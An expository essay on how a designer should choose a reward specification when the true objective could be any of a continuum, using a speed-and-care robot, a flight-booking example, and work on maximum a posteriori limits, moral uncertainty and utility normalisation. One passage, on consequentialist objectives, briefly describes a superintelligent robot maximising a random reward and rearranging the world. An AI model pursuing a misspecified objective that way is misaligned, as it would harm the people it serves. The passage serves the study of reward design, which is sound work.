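# Choosing a reward specification when the true objective could be any of a continuum

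## The decision problem and a running example

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome an agent can bring about, or to each step along the way, with higher numbers for better results. Engineers use reward functions to give a machine its task. In reinforcement learning, a program searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For chess, the function is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess with jobs like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is far from clear what the function should be.

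A reward function is much the same as what decision theorists call a utility function. In a task with many steps, the utility is usually the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted.

The problem is how to act, or build something that will act, without knowing which objective function is right. Each function that might be right is a candidate objective, labeled by a parameter θ (theta). Often θ can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many candidates. The designer's beliefs about θ are then a continuous prior, which is a probability distribution with a density (probability per unit of θ). It assigns probability to ranges of θ but zero probability to any single value. The reward specification is the function the designer gives the machine, which may or may not be one of the candidates.

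### Where the uncertainty comes from

A designer may know which features of an outcome matter but not how much weight to give each one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that has to book a flight for its owner, Alice. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 and a one-hour flight for $9. Alice has said that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has mostly preferred cheaper ones. Both pieces of evidence fit a reward function with one weight on cost and one on time, but they suggest different weights.

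We can restate the weights as the number of dollars an hour is worth to Alice. The nine-hour flight is best if an hour is worth less than $0.25, the five-hour flight if it is worth between $0.25 and $1.33, the two-hour flight between $1.33 and $3, and the one-hour flight above $3. So the continuum of candidate weights leads to only four possible bookings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should keep some probability on weights that favour each of the four, and check with Alice before it books.

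A designer can also be unsure about preferences that are, in some sense, already in her head. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this specification uncertainty in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which concerns how the world works. They assume that a person with enough time could write out her preferences exactly, as a computer program. Until she does, she doesn't know which program she would write, and a distribution over reward functions describes her uncertainty. However, people may not have preferences complete enough to write down, even with unlimited time. Someone who doubts the assumption can still use the distribution, but it becomes harder to say what the "true" objective is.

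A hand-written reward function is also evidence about what its designer wants. Designers check that the function leads to good behaviour in the situations they think of, so its success there is only weak evidence about how it will do in new ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) models a designer as exponentially more likely to write a specification the more true reward it produces in the training environment. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over what she might have meant from the specification she wrote.

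The other big source is behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from watching someone act, and Rawat and Rust survey it together with its older counterpart in economics. The problem in both fields is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, suppose a person faces 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each. The observer has to find 30 rewards, but the person's choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must sum to one. This holds even if the observer already knows how actions lead to consequences and how heavily the person discounts the future.

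There is also a recipe for producing the extra functions. Take a reward function r that fits, pick any function h of the situation, and replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and β the discount factor. Added up over time, the new terms cancel on average, apart from one that depends only on the starting point. The best behaviour therefore stays the same. But the expectation E uses the odds of the environment where the observer did the watching. In an environment with other odds the terms no longer cancel, and two functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can recommend different things.

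In the flight example, a traveller who books the five-hour flight shows only that she values an hour at somewhere between $0.25 and $1.33.

Even that assumes she chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. They then prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. In a less artificial example, someone who is perfectly good at pursuing an objective behaves exactly like someone who is perfectly bad at pursuing its opposite. Longer observation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, and they argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't either, because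 such degenerate pairings are among the simplest. Some assumption about what people want, or about how they go wrong, has to come from outside the data, so a prior over objectives is partly an input, and two careful observers of the same person could reasonably hold different ones.

### Expected utility and regret

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which is the average of an act's possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so she should take the umbrella.

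If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The best choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes the best choice.

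When the objective itself is in doubt, θ takes the place of the weather. Write u(option, θ) for what an option is worth if θ is right, and p(θ) for the density of the prior. The sum becomes an integral:

EU(option) = ∫ u(option, θ) p(θ) dθ.

Treating doubt about what is good just like doubt about rain is a substantive step, and some decision rules refuse to take it.

Regret is the value lost by pursuing the wrong objective. Armstrong and Mindermann define it as the best return attainable under the true reward function minus the return that the chosen behaviour earns under that function. It is zero when the chosen behaviour is optimal and positive otherwise.

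### A robot that trades speed against care

Suppose a robot can work with any mix of speed x and care y, provided that neither is negative and x² + y² is at most 1. Its feasible set, meaning everything it can bring about, is a quarter of a disc. The point (1, 0) is all speed and (0, 1) is all care. With equal speed and care, the robot can have at most about 0.707 of each.

The candidates are angles from 0° to 90°. If θ is the right one, a mix is worth

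x·cos θ + y·sin θ.

At 0° only speed counts, at 90° only care counts, and at 45° they count equally. Geometrically, the formula measures how far the point (x, y) lies from the corner along the direction θ. No point in the quarter-disc is further than 1 from the corner, so the best mix for θ is the point on the rim in that direction, (cos θ, sin θ). Its value is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

Suppose the designer gives the robot specification a, and the robot optimises it perfectly. It chooses the mix (cos a, sin a). If the true objective is θ, that mix is worth cos a·cos θ + sin a·sin θ, which equals cos(a − θ). The value depends only on the size of the error, |a − θ|, and the regret is 1 − cos(a − θ).

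The designer's prior over θ is uniform from 0° to 90°, with density 1/90 per degree. The chance that θ lies between 40° and 50° is 10/90, or about 11%. Here is what two specifications earn for a few values of θ.

| True θ | Specification 0° | Specification 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| 22.5° | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| 67.5° | 0.383 | 0.924 |
| 90° | 0.000 | 0.707 |

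Under a uniform prior, the average earnings are the integral of the earnings over the range divided by the range's length, which is π/2, or about 1.571 radians. Under specification 45° the miss runs from −45° to 45°. The integral of the cosine is the sine, so the total is sin 45° − sin(−45°) = 1.414, and the average is 1.414/1.571 = 0.900. Under specification 0° the miss runs from 0° to 90°, so the total is sin 90° − sin 0° = 1, and the average is 1/1.571 = 0.637. The average regret is 1 minus the average earnings, which is 0.100 for specification 45° and 0.363 for specification 0°.

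Specification 0° isn't worse everywhere. It wins whenever θ is below 22.5°, which has a probability of one in four.

### Choosing an action and choosing a specification

Choosing an action, here a mix of speed and care, while unsure of the objective is a different problem from choosing a function for an optimiser to pursue. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, give the usual reason for choosing a function, which is that in a complex environment the designer doesn't know the best behaviour to build in, so she builds in a goal instead. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also treats separately the case where the preferences belong to a designer and another agent pursues the reward.

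For the speed-and-care robot, the two jobs are equivalent. Giving the robot the value a is an indirect way of picking the mix (cos a, sin a), and under every candidate objective, a mix inside the rim is no better than the mix on the rim in the same direction. In other problems the two jobs can differ, for at least two reasons.

The optimiser may know things that the designer doesn't. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare the best policy chosen in complete ignorance with the best reward function chosen in complete ignorance and then given to an agent that knows its environment. In the cases they consider, choosing the reward function leads to a far worse result. They illustrate this informally with a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there under a random policy, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward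 function does everything in its power to rearrange the world.

The optimiser may also be limited. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines an optimal reward function as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness across a distribution of environments, where fitness measures the true objective. That reward need not resemble the fitness. Sorg and colleagues show how much the two can differ with a simulated bird that hunts worms in a small maze and cannot see a worm until it is on top of it. The designer is certain that she wants the bird to eat worms. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, well below the 0.006 of a bird moving at random. When rewarded mostly for doing what it hadn't done lately, with a small weight on eating, it ate 0.0745. In a companion experiment, once the agent could plan far enough ahead,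 no other reward function could beat the designer's own.

The choice of specification also needs its own measure of success. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use one framework for choosing a plan of action and choosing a reward function. Either choice incurs a loss that depends on the unknown true reward. For a plan, the loss is regret. For a reward function whose eventual use is still unknown, they suggest a distance between that function and the true one. They also point out that the best function by their worst-case standard may lie outside the set of candidates. Most existing methods draw an arbitrary candidate that fits the data and optimise it as if it were true, and Lazzati and Metelli see no clear reason why that should work well.

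However, the distance between two objective functions is a poor guide to how differently an optimiser will act on them. The product x·y isn't on the designer's list and doesn't look much like anything on it, but a robot told to maximise it will still settle on 0.707 each of x and y, exactly as it would under specification 45°.

### What the answer turns on

In the example, 45° does better on average than 0° (0.900 versus 0.637), but this result depends on several assumptions that a real designer might not be justified in making.

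Every candidate's best mix is worth exactly 1, so complete success for someone who values only speed counts the same as complete success for someone who values only care. We can't check this equivalence by observing behaviour, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Any common scale for the candidates would have to come from something else.

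Small misses also cause very little loss. The loss is 0.015 at 10° off and 0.060 at 20° off. A surgeon or a locksmith might face a much larger penalty for a near miss. How does the best specification change with the size of that penalty?

We also assume that every feasible mix has a utility between 0 and 1 under every candidate. If some candidates attached enormous values to some outcomes, the average might not give usable advice, or might not even exist. Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on consequentialist objectives, where the true reward always lies between −1 and 1.

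Finally, the designer picks one specification before she learns more. Waiting has drawbacks. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues remark, nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. But some questions are easy to ask, so it also matters whether the robot can learn more about θ before it acts, and how much that would be worth.

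## What follows from every candidate having probability zero

Specification 45° does well on average for the speed-and-care robot, but the designer can be sure that it isn't exactly right. Under her uniform prior, the chance that θ lies within 1° of 45° is 2/90, or 2.2%. The chance falls to 0.22% for within 0.1° and 0.022% for within 0.01°. The chance that θ is exactly 45° is smaller than the chance for any such range, however narrow, so it must be zero. The same is true of every other angle. An angle with probability zero can still be the right one, because some angle has to be.

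### An argument against committing to anything

Someone might conclude that the designer has no business choosing a specification at all:

1. Under a continuous prior, every candidate objective has probability zero of being the right one.
2. A designer should commit to a specification only if it is probably right.
3. So she should not commit to any specification.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise holds for every prior with a density. Choosing a function outside the candidates doesn't help, because the designer believes it has no chance of being right either.

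The problem is the second premise, which would also rule out many choices that don't involve a continuum. If θ could only be a whole number of degrees, there would be 91 candidates with a probability of 1.1% each, and none of them would be "probably right". Tailors also cut sleeves knowing that the length won't be exactly right.

We could weaken the premise to require only that a specification have some chance of being right, but it would still lead to bad choices. Suppose the designer learns that θ is either 0° or 90°, with a probability of one half each. Specification 45° is now certainly wrong because it matches neither candidate. But it earns 0.707 whichever candidate is true, while specifications 0° and 90° each earn either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If she goes by expected results, she should choose 45°, even though only the other two might be right.

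With the uniform prior, specification 45° is attractive because a near miss loses little of what the robot could have achieved. A 10° miss loses 1.5%, and a 5° miss loses 0.4%. The miss has a 22% chance of being under 10° and a 44% chance of being under 20°.

If the designer declines to commit and the robot stands still, it produces no speed and no care, which is worth 0 under every candidate, whereas specification 45° earns at least 0.707 under every candidate. A designer who follows the argument to its conclusion therefore gets an outcome she knows is worse, whatever the true objective is.

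The standard theory of choice does not support the second premise. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out five axioms for consistent preferences between options, such as transitivity. The only criterion compatible with these axioms is to minimise expected loss, or equivalently to maximise expected utility. By that criterion, the chance that an option is exactly right matters only if the designer's losses depend on it. People do reject some of the axioms, but the fact that points have probability zero isn't a reason to do so.

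The argument does defeat a different rule, which is to choose the candidate most likely to be true. Under a continuous prior every candidate has probability zero, so none is more probable than another. The designer therefore shouldn't believe that 45° is the right objective, and she can't defend it as the most likely one, but she can defend it as the specification with the best expected result.

### Scoring exact matches

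A loss function that counts only exact correctness assigns a loss of 0 if the specification matches the true θ and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability of being wrong. When there are finitely many candidates, or infinitely many that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, minimising this loss means choosing the most probable candidate, as Evans and Jang (2011) confirm in *Inferences from Prior-based Loss Functions*.

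With a continuous prior, every specification has an expected loss of exactly 1, so all of them tie. Even 135°, which the designer has ruled out, has the same expected loss as 45°. This result is strange, but it isn't a flaw in expected utility, because someone who cared only about hitting θ exactly would have no reason to prefer one guess to another based on their expected results. The robot's designer, however, cares how close her guess is, and she loses very little if it is off by a degree or two.

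Exact-match scoring can lead to a poor choice even when it doesn't end in a tie. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that only speed matters, so that θ is exactly 0°, and spreads the other 90% evenly over the range. The first premise of the argument now fails, because 0° has a positive probability. Exact-match scoring selects 0°, since every other angle still has probability zero. But specification 0° earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.637 = 0.673 on average, while specification 45° earns 0.1 × 0.707 + 0.9 × 0.900 = 0.881.

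Evans and Jang give an example with only two candidates. A diagnostic test comes out positive for 5% of healthy people and 80% of people with a certain disease. If the disease is rare enough, the most probable diagnosis is "healthy" even after a positive test. At a prevalence of 1%, someone who tests positive has about a 14% chance of having the disease. A doctor who always gives the most probable diagnosis is then wrong about only 1% of people, which is the lowest error rate possible, but misses everyone who is ill, because minimising the error rate treats all mistakes as equally serious.

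### The mode as the limit of narrower tolerances

The usual way to make "choose the most likely candidate" usable is to allow a small tolerance and then shrink it. A specification scores 1 if it lies within the tolerance of the true θ, and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is the probability that θ lies within the tolerance of it, which can be positive under a continuous prior.

Under a uniform prior, allowing a tolerance does not single out a best specification. With a tolerance of 5°, every specification from 5° to 85° has the same 11% chance of a hit, meaning that it falls within 5° of the true objective. Suppose instead that the designer's density rises linearly from zero at 0° to a peak at 30°, then falls linearly to zero at 90°. With a tolerance of 15°, the best specification is 35°, which has a 56% chance of a hit. With a tolerance of 3° it is 31°, with a 13% chance, and with 0.3° it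 is 30.1°, with a 1.3% chance. The best specification is slightly above 30° each time because the density falls more slowly on that side. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the chance of a hit also goes to zero, but the best specification approaches 30°, the mode of the density.

The maximum a posteriori estimate is the mode of a distribution that has been updated on data. In *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, Bassett and Deride (2018) prove that this estimate is not always the limit of the best choices as the tolerance goes to zero. Many textbooks present the common view that it always is.

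Among bands of equal width, the most probable one can be centred away from the mode, however narrow the bands are. The criticised reasoning, which is easy to accept, is that a narrow band's probability is roughly its width times the density at its centre, so the most probable band should be centred where the density is highest. At almost every point this approximation becomes exact as the band narrows, but some points need a much narrower band than others before it is accurate. The mismatch with the mode can persist if no width is narrow enough for all points at once.

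In their counterexample, θ can be any real number. The density has a spike at 0, where it reaches its maximum of 1, and it drops steeply as soon as θ moves away from 0. It also has plateaus starting near 1, 2, 3 and so on. The plateau at n is about 1/2ⁿ wide and has height 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so later plateaus are narrower and their heights approach 1 without reaching it. The spike has area 1/3 and the plateaus have a total area of 2/3, so this is a proper probability density.

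A band centred on the spike includes some of the steep drop on both sides. For each band width that Bassett and Deride use (1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on), there is a plateau of almost exactly that width, nearly as high as the tip of the spike.

| Width of band | Probability of the band centred on the spike | Probability of a band on a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.167 | 0.182 (plateau at 2) |
| 1/16 | 0.052 | 0.058 (plateau at 4) |
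| 1/64 | 0.0143 | 0.0154 (plateau at 6) |

For every tolerance, the best choice lies on a plateau. As the tolerance shrinks, that choice moves from 2 to 4 to 6 and on towards infinity, and it never comes near the mode at 0.

Bassett and Deride also show that if the density is finite at its peak, the mode's score approaches the best score as the band narrows, once both scores are divided by the band's width. In the table, the spike's probability is 92% of the plateau's in the first row and 93% in the third, and the ratio eventually goes to 1. But a choice can score nearly as well as the best choice while being very far from it, and the textbook argument treats these two kinds of closeness as the same.

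They then give a condition that repairs the result. For some height, the points where the density exceeds that height must form a bounded set containing at least a small interval (or a small ball, if θ has several dimensions). The best choices then have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a mode. The counterexample fails the condition because, for any height below 1, infinitely many plateaus rise above it, spread along the whole line. Densities with a single peak meet the condition, and so do log-concave densities, which include the normal distribution.

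The robot's designer avoids this problem because her angles all lie between 0° and 90°, which bounds the set, and any reasonably smooth density will exceed some height over a small interval. A designer who puts no upper limit on how many dollars an hour could be worth to a traveller would have to check whether it arises. In more general spaces the definition also needs care, and *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators in metric spaces* (2023) classifies a family of definitions that use shrinking balls.

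However, a proof that the limit exists is not a reason to choose it. The mode suits someone who loses everything if she misses by more than a tiny amount, and loses no more by missing further. For the density that peaks at 30°, the specification with the best expected result under the robot's own loss function is about 40°, which earns 0.948 on average compared with 0.934 for the mode. The difference is small here, but the mode isn't the best choice in general, and other loss functions would favour the mean, the median or something else.

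### The peak depends on the label

The mode also depends on how the designer labels the candidates. So far we have labelled them by the angle θ, but we could equally use the weight on care, sin θ, or the weight on speed, cos θ. Either works as a label because no two angles from 0° to 90° share a sine or a cosine.

Take the uniform prior over angles and write it in terms of s = sin θ. The probability of any range of candidates stays the same, but the ranges now have different lengths. Weights on care between 0 and 0.1 correspond to angles between 0° and 5.7°, which have a probability of 6.4%. Weights between 0.9 and 1 correspond to angles between 64.2° and 90°, which have a probability of 28.7%. Both ranges are 0.1 long, so the density is much higher near s = 1. To find it exactly, we divide the old density by the rate at which the new label changes as the angle changes, which gives

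p(s) = (2/π) / √(1 − s²).

This density increases with s and goes to infinity at s = 1, which is pure care. In terms of c = cos θ, the same prior has the same formula with c in place of s, so its density goes to infinity at c = 1, which is pure speed. Where a designer's beliefs peak therefore depends on whether she expresses them as a weight on care or a weight on speed, and if she expresses them as an angle, they have no peak.

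Ratios have the same problem. The designer could use the weight on care divided by the weight on speed, which is similar to asking how many dollars an hour is worth. Her density then peaks at zero, which is pure speed. If she inverts the ratio, the density peaks at pure care. She could put the peak at any angle by choosing a label that changes very slowly there.

The tolerance argument can't settle which label is right, because a tolerance has to be stated in terms of some label. "Within 0.01" gives one set of bands when we measure in angles and another when we measure in weights, and narrowing the bands doesn't remove the difference. The expected earnings of the 45° specification are 0.900 under any label, because they depend on what the robot does and what that is worth, and relabelling the candidates changes neither.

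Evans and Jang call this dependence a serious defect of mode-based methods, since there is usually no good reason for an analysis to depend on the label. They instead divide the density after seeing the data by the density before, and choose the value of θ with the highest ratio, which is the candidate whose density increased proportionally the most. Changing the label multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

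That is an improvement for a statistician with data, but not for a designer who has only her prior. Without data, her posterior density equals her prior density, so the ratio is 1 for every candidate and the candidates are tied again.

### Following the theory you believe most

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows the theory she thinks most probable. In the more careful version in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022), an option is acceptable if some theory permits it and the person thinks no other theory is more probable. Gustafsson thinks many people deal with moral uncertainty this way, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. Part of the rule's appeal is that nobody has to compare stakes across theories.

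A common objection to My Favourite Theory is that its answer depends on how finely we divide up the theories. In William MacAskill's version, someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much more they matter, so her credence is split among many versions. Say she has 3% credence in each of 32 versions and 4% in utilitarianism, on which a benefit counts the same whoever gets it. Suppose all 32 versions recommend one option and utilitarianism recommends another. My Favourite Theory requires her to follow utilitarianism, even though she is 96% sure it's wrong. If we had counted prioritarianism as one theory, she would have had to choose the option it recommends.

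Gustafsson repeats a reply he first gave with Olle Torpman in 2014. On this reply, two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. This removes the arbitrariness, because the person's own expectations settle what counts as one theory. It doesn't remove the odd verdict about prioritarianism, since the 32 versions might well prescribe different things in some future choice.

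Gustafsson defends that verdict by asking what the objection rests on. It may rest on My Favourite Option, the principle that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. But that principle is open to value pumps, series of choices that leave a person worse off even though she follows the principle at every step. The objection may instead rest on the intuition that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. Gustafsson replies that if they do, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. A critic could also say only that a theory with tiny credence shouldn't decide the matter. He regards this as a weaker form of My Favourite Option that is still open to value pumps, just as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. And if My Favourite Theory is biased against theories that contain an arbitrary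 number, he thinks the bias may be deserved, because arbitrariness counts against a theory.

Gustafsson argues from cases with two theories. He doesn't argue for the following result about a continuum, but it is a short inference from his definitions. If each candidate objective for the robot counts as a theory, then any two angles give different theories by Gustafsson and Torpman's test, because their best mixes differ. Each theory has credence zero, so they all tie for favourite. The robot may therefore choose any point on the rim of the quarter-disc, from all speed to all care, because each is the best mix for some candidate. My Favourite Option doesn't narrow the choice among these mixes either, because each has probability zero of being the best one.

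The test can still make the rule usable when there are only a few options. In the example of Alice's flight, a continuum of possible values for an hour leads to only four bookings. Suppose an hour is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $4 to her, and she is certain she'll never face another choice between time and money. All values that lead to the same booking then count as one theory. The two-hour flight is best for values between $1.33 and $3, which have a probability of 42%. The probability is 27% for the five-hour flight, 25% for the one-hour flight and 6% for the nine-hour flight. So the assistant should book the two-hour flight.

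But the four groups of theories may not survive if Alice might fly again at prices nobody can foresee. Any two different values of an hour rank some possible pair of flights differently. Unless she is certain she'll never be offered such a pair, the two values count as different theories, so the groups split into single values, each with credence zero. It seems strange that the right flight for tomorrow should depend on whether Alice might book a different one next year.

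If the robot's designer groups the angles into broader families, the most probable family depends on where she draws the boundaries. Suppose she counts 0°–20° as "speed", 20°–70° as "balance" and 70°–90° as "care". Balance is then the most probable, at 56%. If she moves one boundary, so that speed covers 0°–50° and balance covers 50°–70°, speed becomes the most probable, also at 56%. She would need a reason for choosing one set of boundaries over another, and she would still have to decide which angle to use within the most probable family.

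Christian Tarsney's proposal, which Gustafsson also describes, is more promising. It is to group together all theories whose values we can compare, and follow the combined verdict of the most plausible group. We have assumed that all the robot's candidates are on one scale, so they would form a single group. If "combined" means averaged by probability, Tarsney's rule gives the same answer here as maximising expected utility, and has little to do with picking a favourite.

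Gustafsson himself now rejects My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to how we count theories. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories, and you're about to hear an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't yet know which. Afterwards you'll choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the argument supports and 1 according to the other. Under My Favourite Theory, you'll choose the risky option whichever theory the argument supports.

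Before you hear the argument, you can evaluate this plan by either theory. If that theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The plan is therefore worse in expectation according to both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing their units. You could avoid the problem by sticking to a plan you made at the start, but Gustafsson objects that you would then be ignoring new moral evidence.

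He shows that My Favourite Option and several other rules that avoid comparing stakes have the same problem, and he thinks the problem is general. Without such comparisons, you know only that two theories disagree and that you find one slightly more credible, so it's hard to see what you could do except follow that one. You have a reason to take the safe option only if you can say that the 3 points at stake according to one theory are more than the 1 point at stake according to the other.

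## Putting the candidates on one scale

Averaging over candidate objectives also requires comparing stakes, because it adds up amounts that come from different functions. Those amounts need a common unit.

Rescaling a candidate doesn't change its own preferences, but rescaling some candidates and not others can change which specification has the best average. Suppose the robot's designer multiplies every candidate above 45° by 10. The candidate at 60° still ranks all the mixes as before, and its best mix is still the one in the direction 60°. But under the uniform prior, a specification a now earns an average proportional to

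[sin a − sin(a − 45°)] + 10·[sin(a − 45°) + cos a].

The first bracket comes from the candidates below 45° and the second from those above. The expression simplifies to 7.36·sin a + 3.64·cos a, which is highest at about 64°, where tan a = 7.36/3.64. The best specification has moved by 19°, although the preferences each candidate represents have not changed.

More generally, suppose we multiply each candidate by its own positive number k(θ) and add its own constant c(θ). The expected utility of an option becomes

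∫ k(θ) u(option, θ) p(θ) dθ + ∫ c(θ) p(θ) dθ.

The second integral is the same for every option, so each candidate's zero point doesn't affect the choice. The units do affect it, because k(θ) multiplies the density p(θ), which has the same effect as changing the prior. Multiplying the candidates above 45° by 10 leads to the same choice as raising their total probability from 50% to 91%. With the right k(θ), the designer could make any angle strictly between 0° and 90° optimal.

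Economists have the same difficulty when they compare people. If Ann wants the window open and Bob wants it shut, we can find out what each would give up to get their way, but we can't infer from this whose preference is stronger. With moral theories, the obvious one-to-one exchange rate can be a bad one. In a population of a million, one extra unit of well-being for everybody raises the total by a million and the average by one. As Gustafsson notes, treating a unit of average well-being as equal to a unit of total well-being would therefore give average utilitarianism almost no influence on most choices. He compares the problem to converting pounds to dollars, which doesn't require a world currency but does require an exchange rate that isn't arbitrary.

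### Expected expected utility

A program that acts for a user whose preferences it doesn't fully know has to average over the possible results of each act, and then over the utility functions the user might have. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, warns that decisions made this way are sensitive to exactly how we represent the utility functions. He uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when this double average makes sense.

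The formula above gives one sufficient condition, which is that some outcome A is better than some outcome B by the same amount under every candidate. If this holds, we can fix all the units by dividing each candidate by its own gap between A and B. We can infer from a candidate's preferences whether A is better than B, but not whether the gap is the same size under another candidate, so we have to add that as an assumption.

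A and B are usually the best and worst possible outcomes. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) describes a system that asks a user questions before it decides for her. A POMDP is a model of step-by-step choice in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's utility function. Boutilier gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0, and places a probability density over the utilities of the rest. The system can then ask whether the user would prefer a certain outcome or a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent, the certain outcome has utility 0.7.

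Such questions place an outcome between the two endpoints, but they don't measure how much the distance between the endpoints matters. One hypothesis might be that a user cares intensely about the decision, and another that she hardly cares. If both imply the same answers to every gamble, they are identical on the 0-to-1 scale.

For the robot, standing still is a worst outcome under every candidate, but no outcome is best under all of them, since all speed is best at 0° and all care is best at 90°. The designer could use the mix with 0.707 of each as her upper reference point and give it utility 1 under every candidate. Complete success would then be worth 1 at 45° but 1.41 at 0° and 90°. By symmetry, specification 45° would still be best under the uniform prior, but under a lopsided prior this choice of reference point could change which specification is best.

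Boutilier acknowledges in a footnote that the average needs "calibration assumptions", and suggests that an uneasy reader think of utility as expected monetary value or some other surrogate. Money is only one possible common unit, and different units can lead to different choices. Suppose Alice needs a flight, and an hour of her time is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0.10 to $4 to her. We can express each flight's total cost in dollars by converting the hours, or in hours by converting the dollars. On average, an hour is worth $2.05 and a dollar is worth 0.946 hours.

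| Flight | Average cost in dollars | Average cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours, $1 | 19.45 | 9.95 |
| 5 hours, $2 | 12.25 | 6.89 |
| 2 hours, $6 | 10.10 | 7.68 |
| 1 hour, $9 | 11.05 | 9.51 |

The two-hour flight has the lowest average in dollars, but the five-hour flight has the lowest average in hours, even though both columns use the same candidates and probabilities. Averaging in dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to Alice whichever candidate is right, while averaging in hours assumes the same about an hour. The assistant can't make both assumptions, because the dollar value of an hour differs between candidates.

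### Equal ranges and equal variances

Another approach, range normalisation, rescales every candidate so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Gustafsson discusses a version of this rule adapted from the philosopher Ted Lockhart. The rule doesn't require the candidates to agree on which option is best, and it undoes any arbitrary multiplication. If the designer has multiplied the candidates above 45° by 10, range normalisation divides them by 10 again, and the best specification returns to 45°.

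The robot's original scale was already normalised in this way, so the case for 45° assumes that complete success matters equally under every candidate.

This assumption can be hard to defend. If Ann and Bob share a decision, giving them equal influence may be fair. But a designer who is unsure about a single objective isn't trying to be fair to her candidates, since at most one of them is right. If she thinks a lot is at stake under one candidate and very little under another, equal ranges discard that difference, which she would want to take into account.

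Range normalisation also uses only the two extreme options, whereas variance normalisation uses all of them. For each candidate, we calculate the variance of the options' values, which is their average squared distance from the mean, and then rescale the values so that every candidate has the same variance. Gustafsson describes the idea as giving two theories equal influence if we have equal credence in them.

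But the variance depends on which options we include and how we weight them. If we distribute the robot's options evenly over the whole quarter-disc, the candidate at 45° has a somewhat smaller spread than the candidate at 0°, and equalising the variances multiplies the 45° candidate by 1.2 relative to the 0° candidate. If we include only the mixes on the rim, distributed evenly by angle, the factor is 3.5, because all the rim mixes are fairly good under the 45° candidate and some are worthless under the 0° candidate. Including the mixes inside the rim therefore changes the candidates' relative weights, even though the robot would never choose those mixes.

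To reduce this dependence, MacAskill and his co-authors weight the possible options by a probability measure, and they suggest using a person's fundamental prior as that measure. Splitting one option into two more specific versions then doesn't change the variance, as long as the two weights add up to the original. Gustafsson objects that adding a duplicate option can still change the variance, and that a person's past priors shouldn't determine what she ought to do now. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato that the measure is ad hoc.

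### Votes in proportion to credence

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suppose that some moral theories have no common scale. They would average the comparable theories, then give each remaining theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of how large or small its numbers are. They tested two ways of doing this in small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. The two theories in these tests are a simple utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and a simple deontology, which counts only the harm the agent causes.

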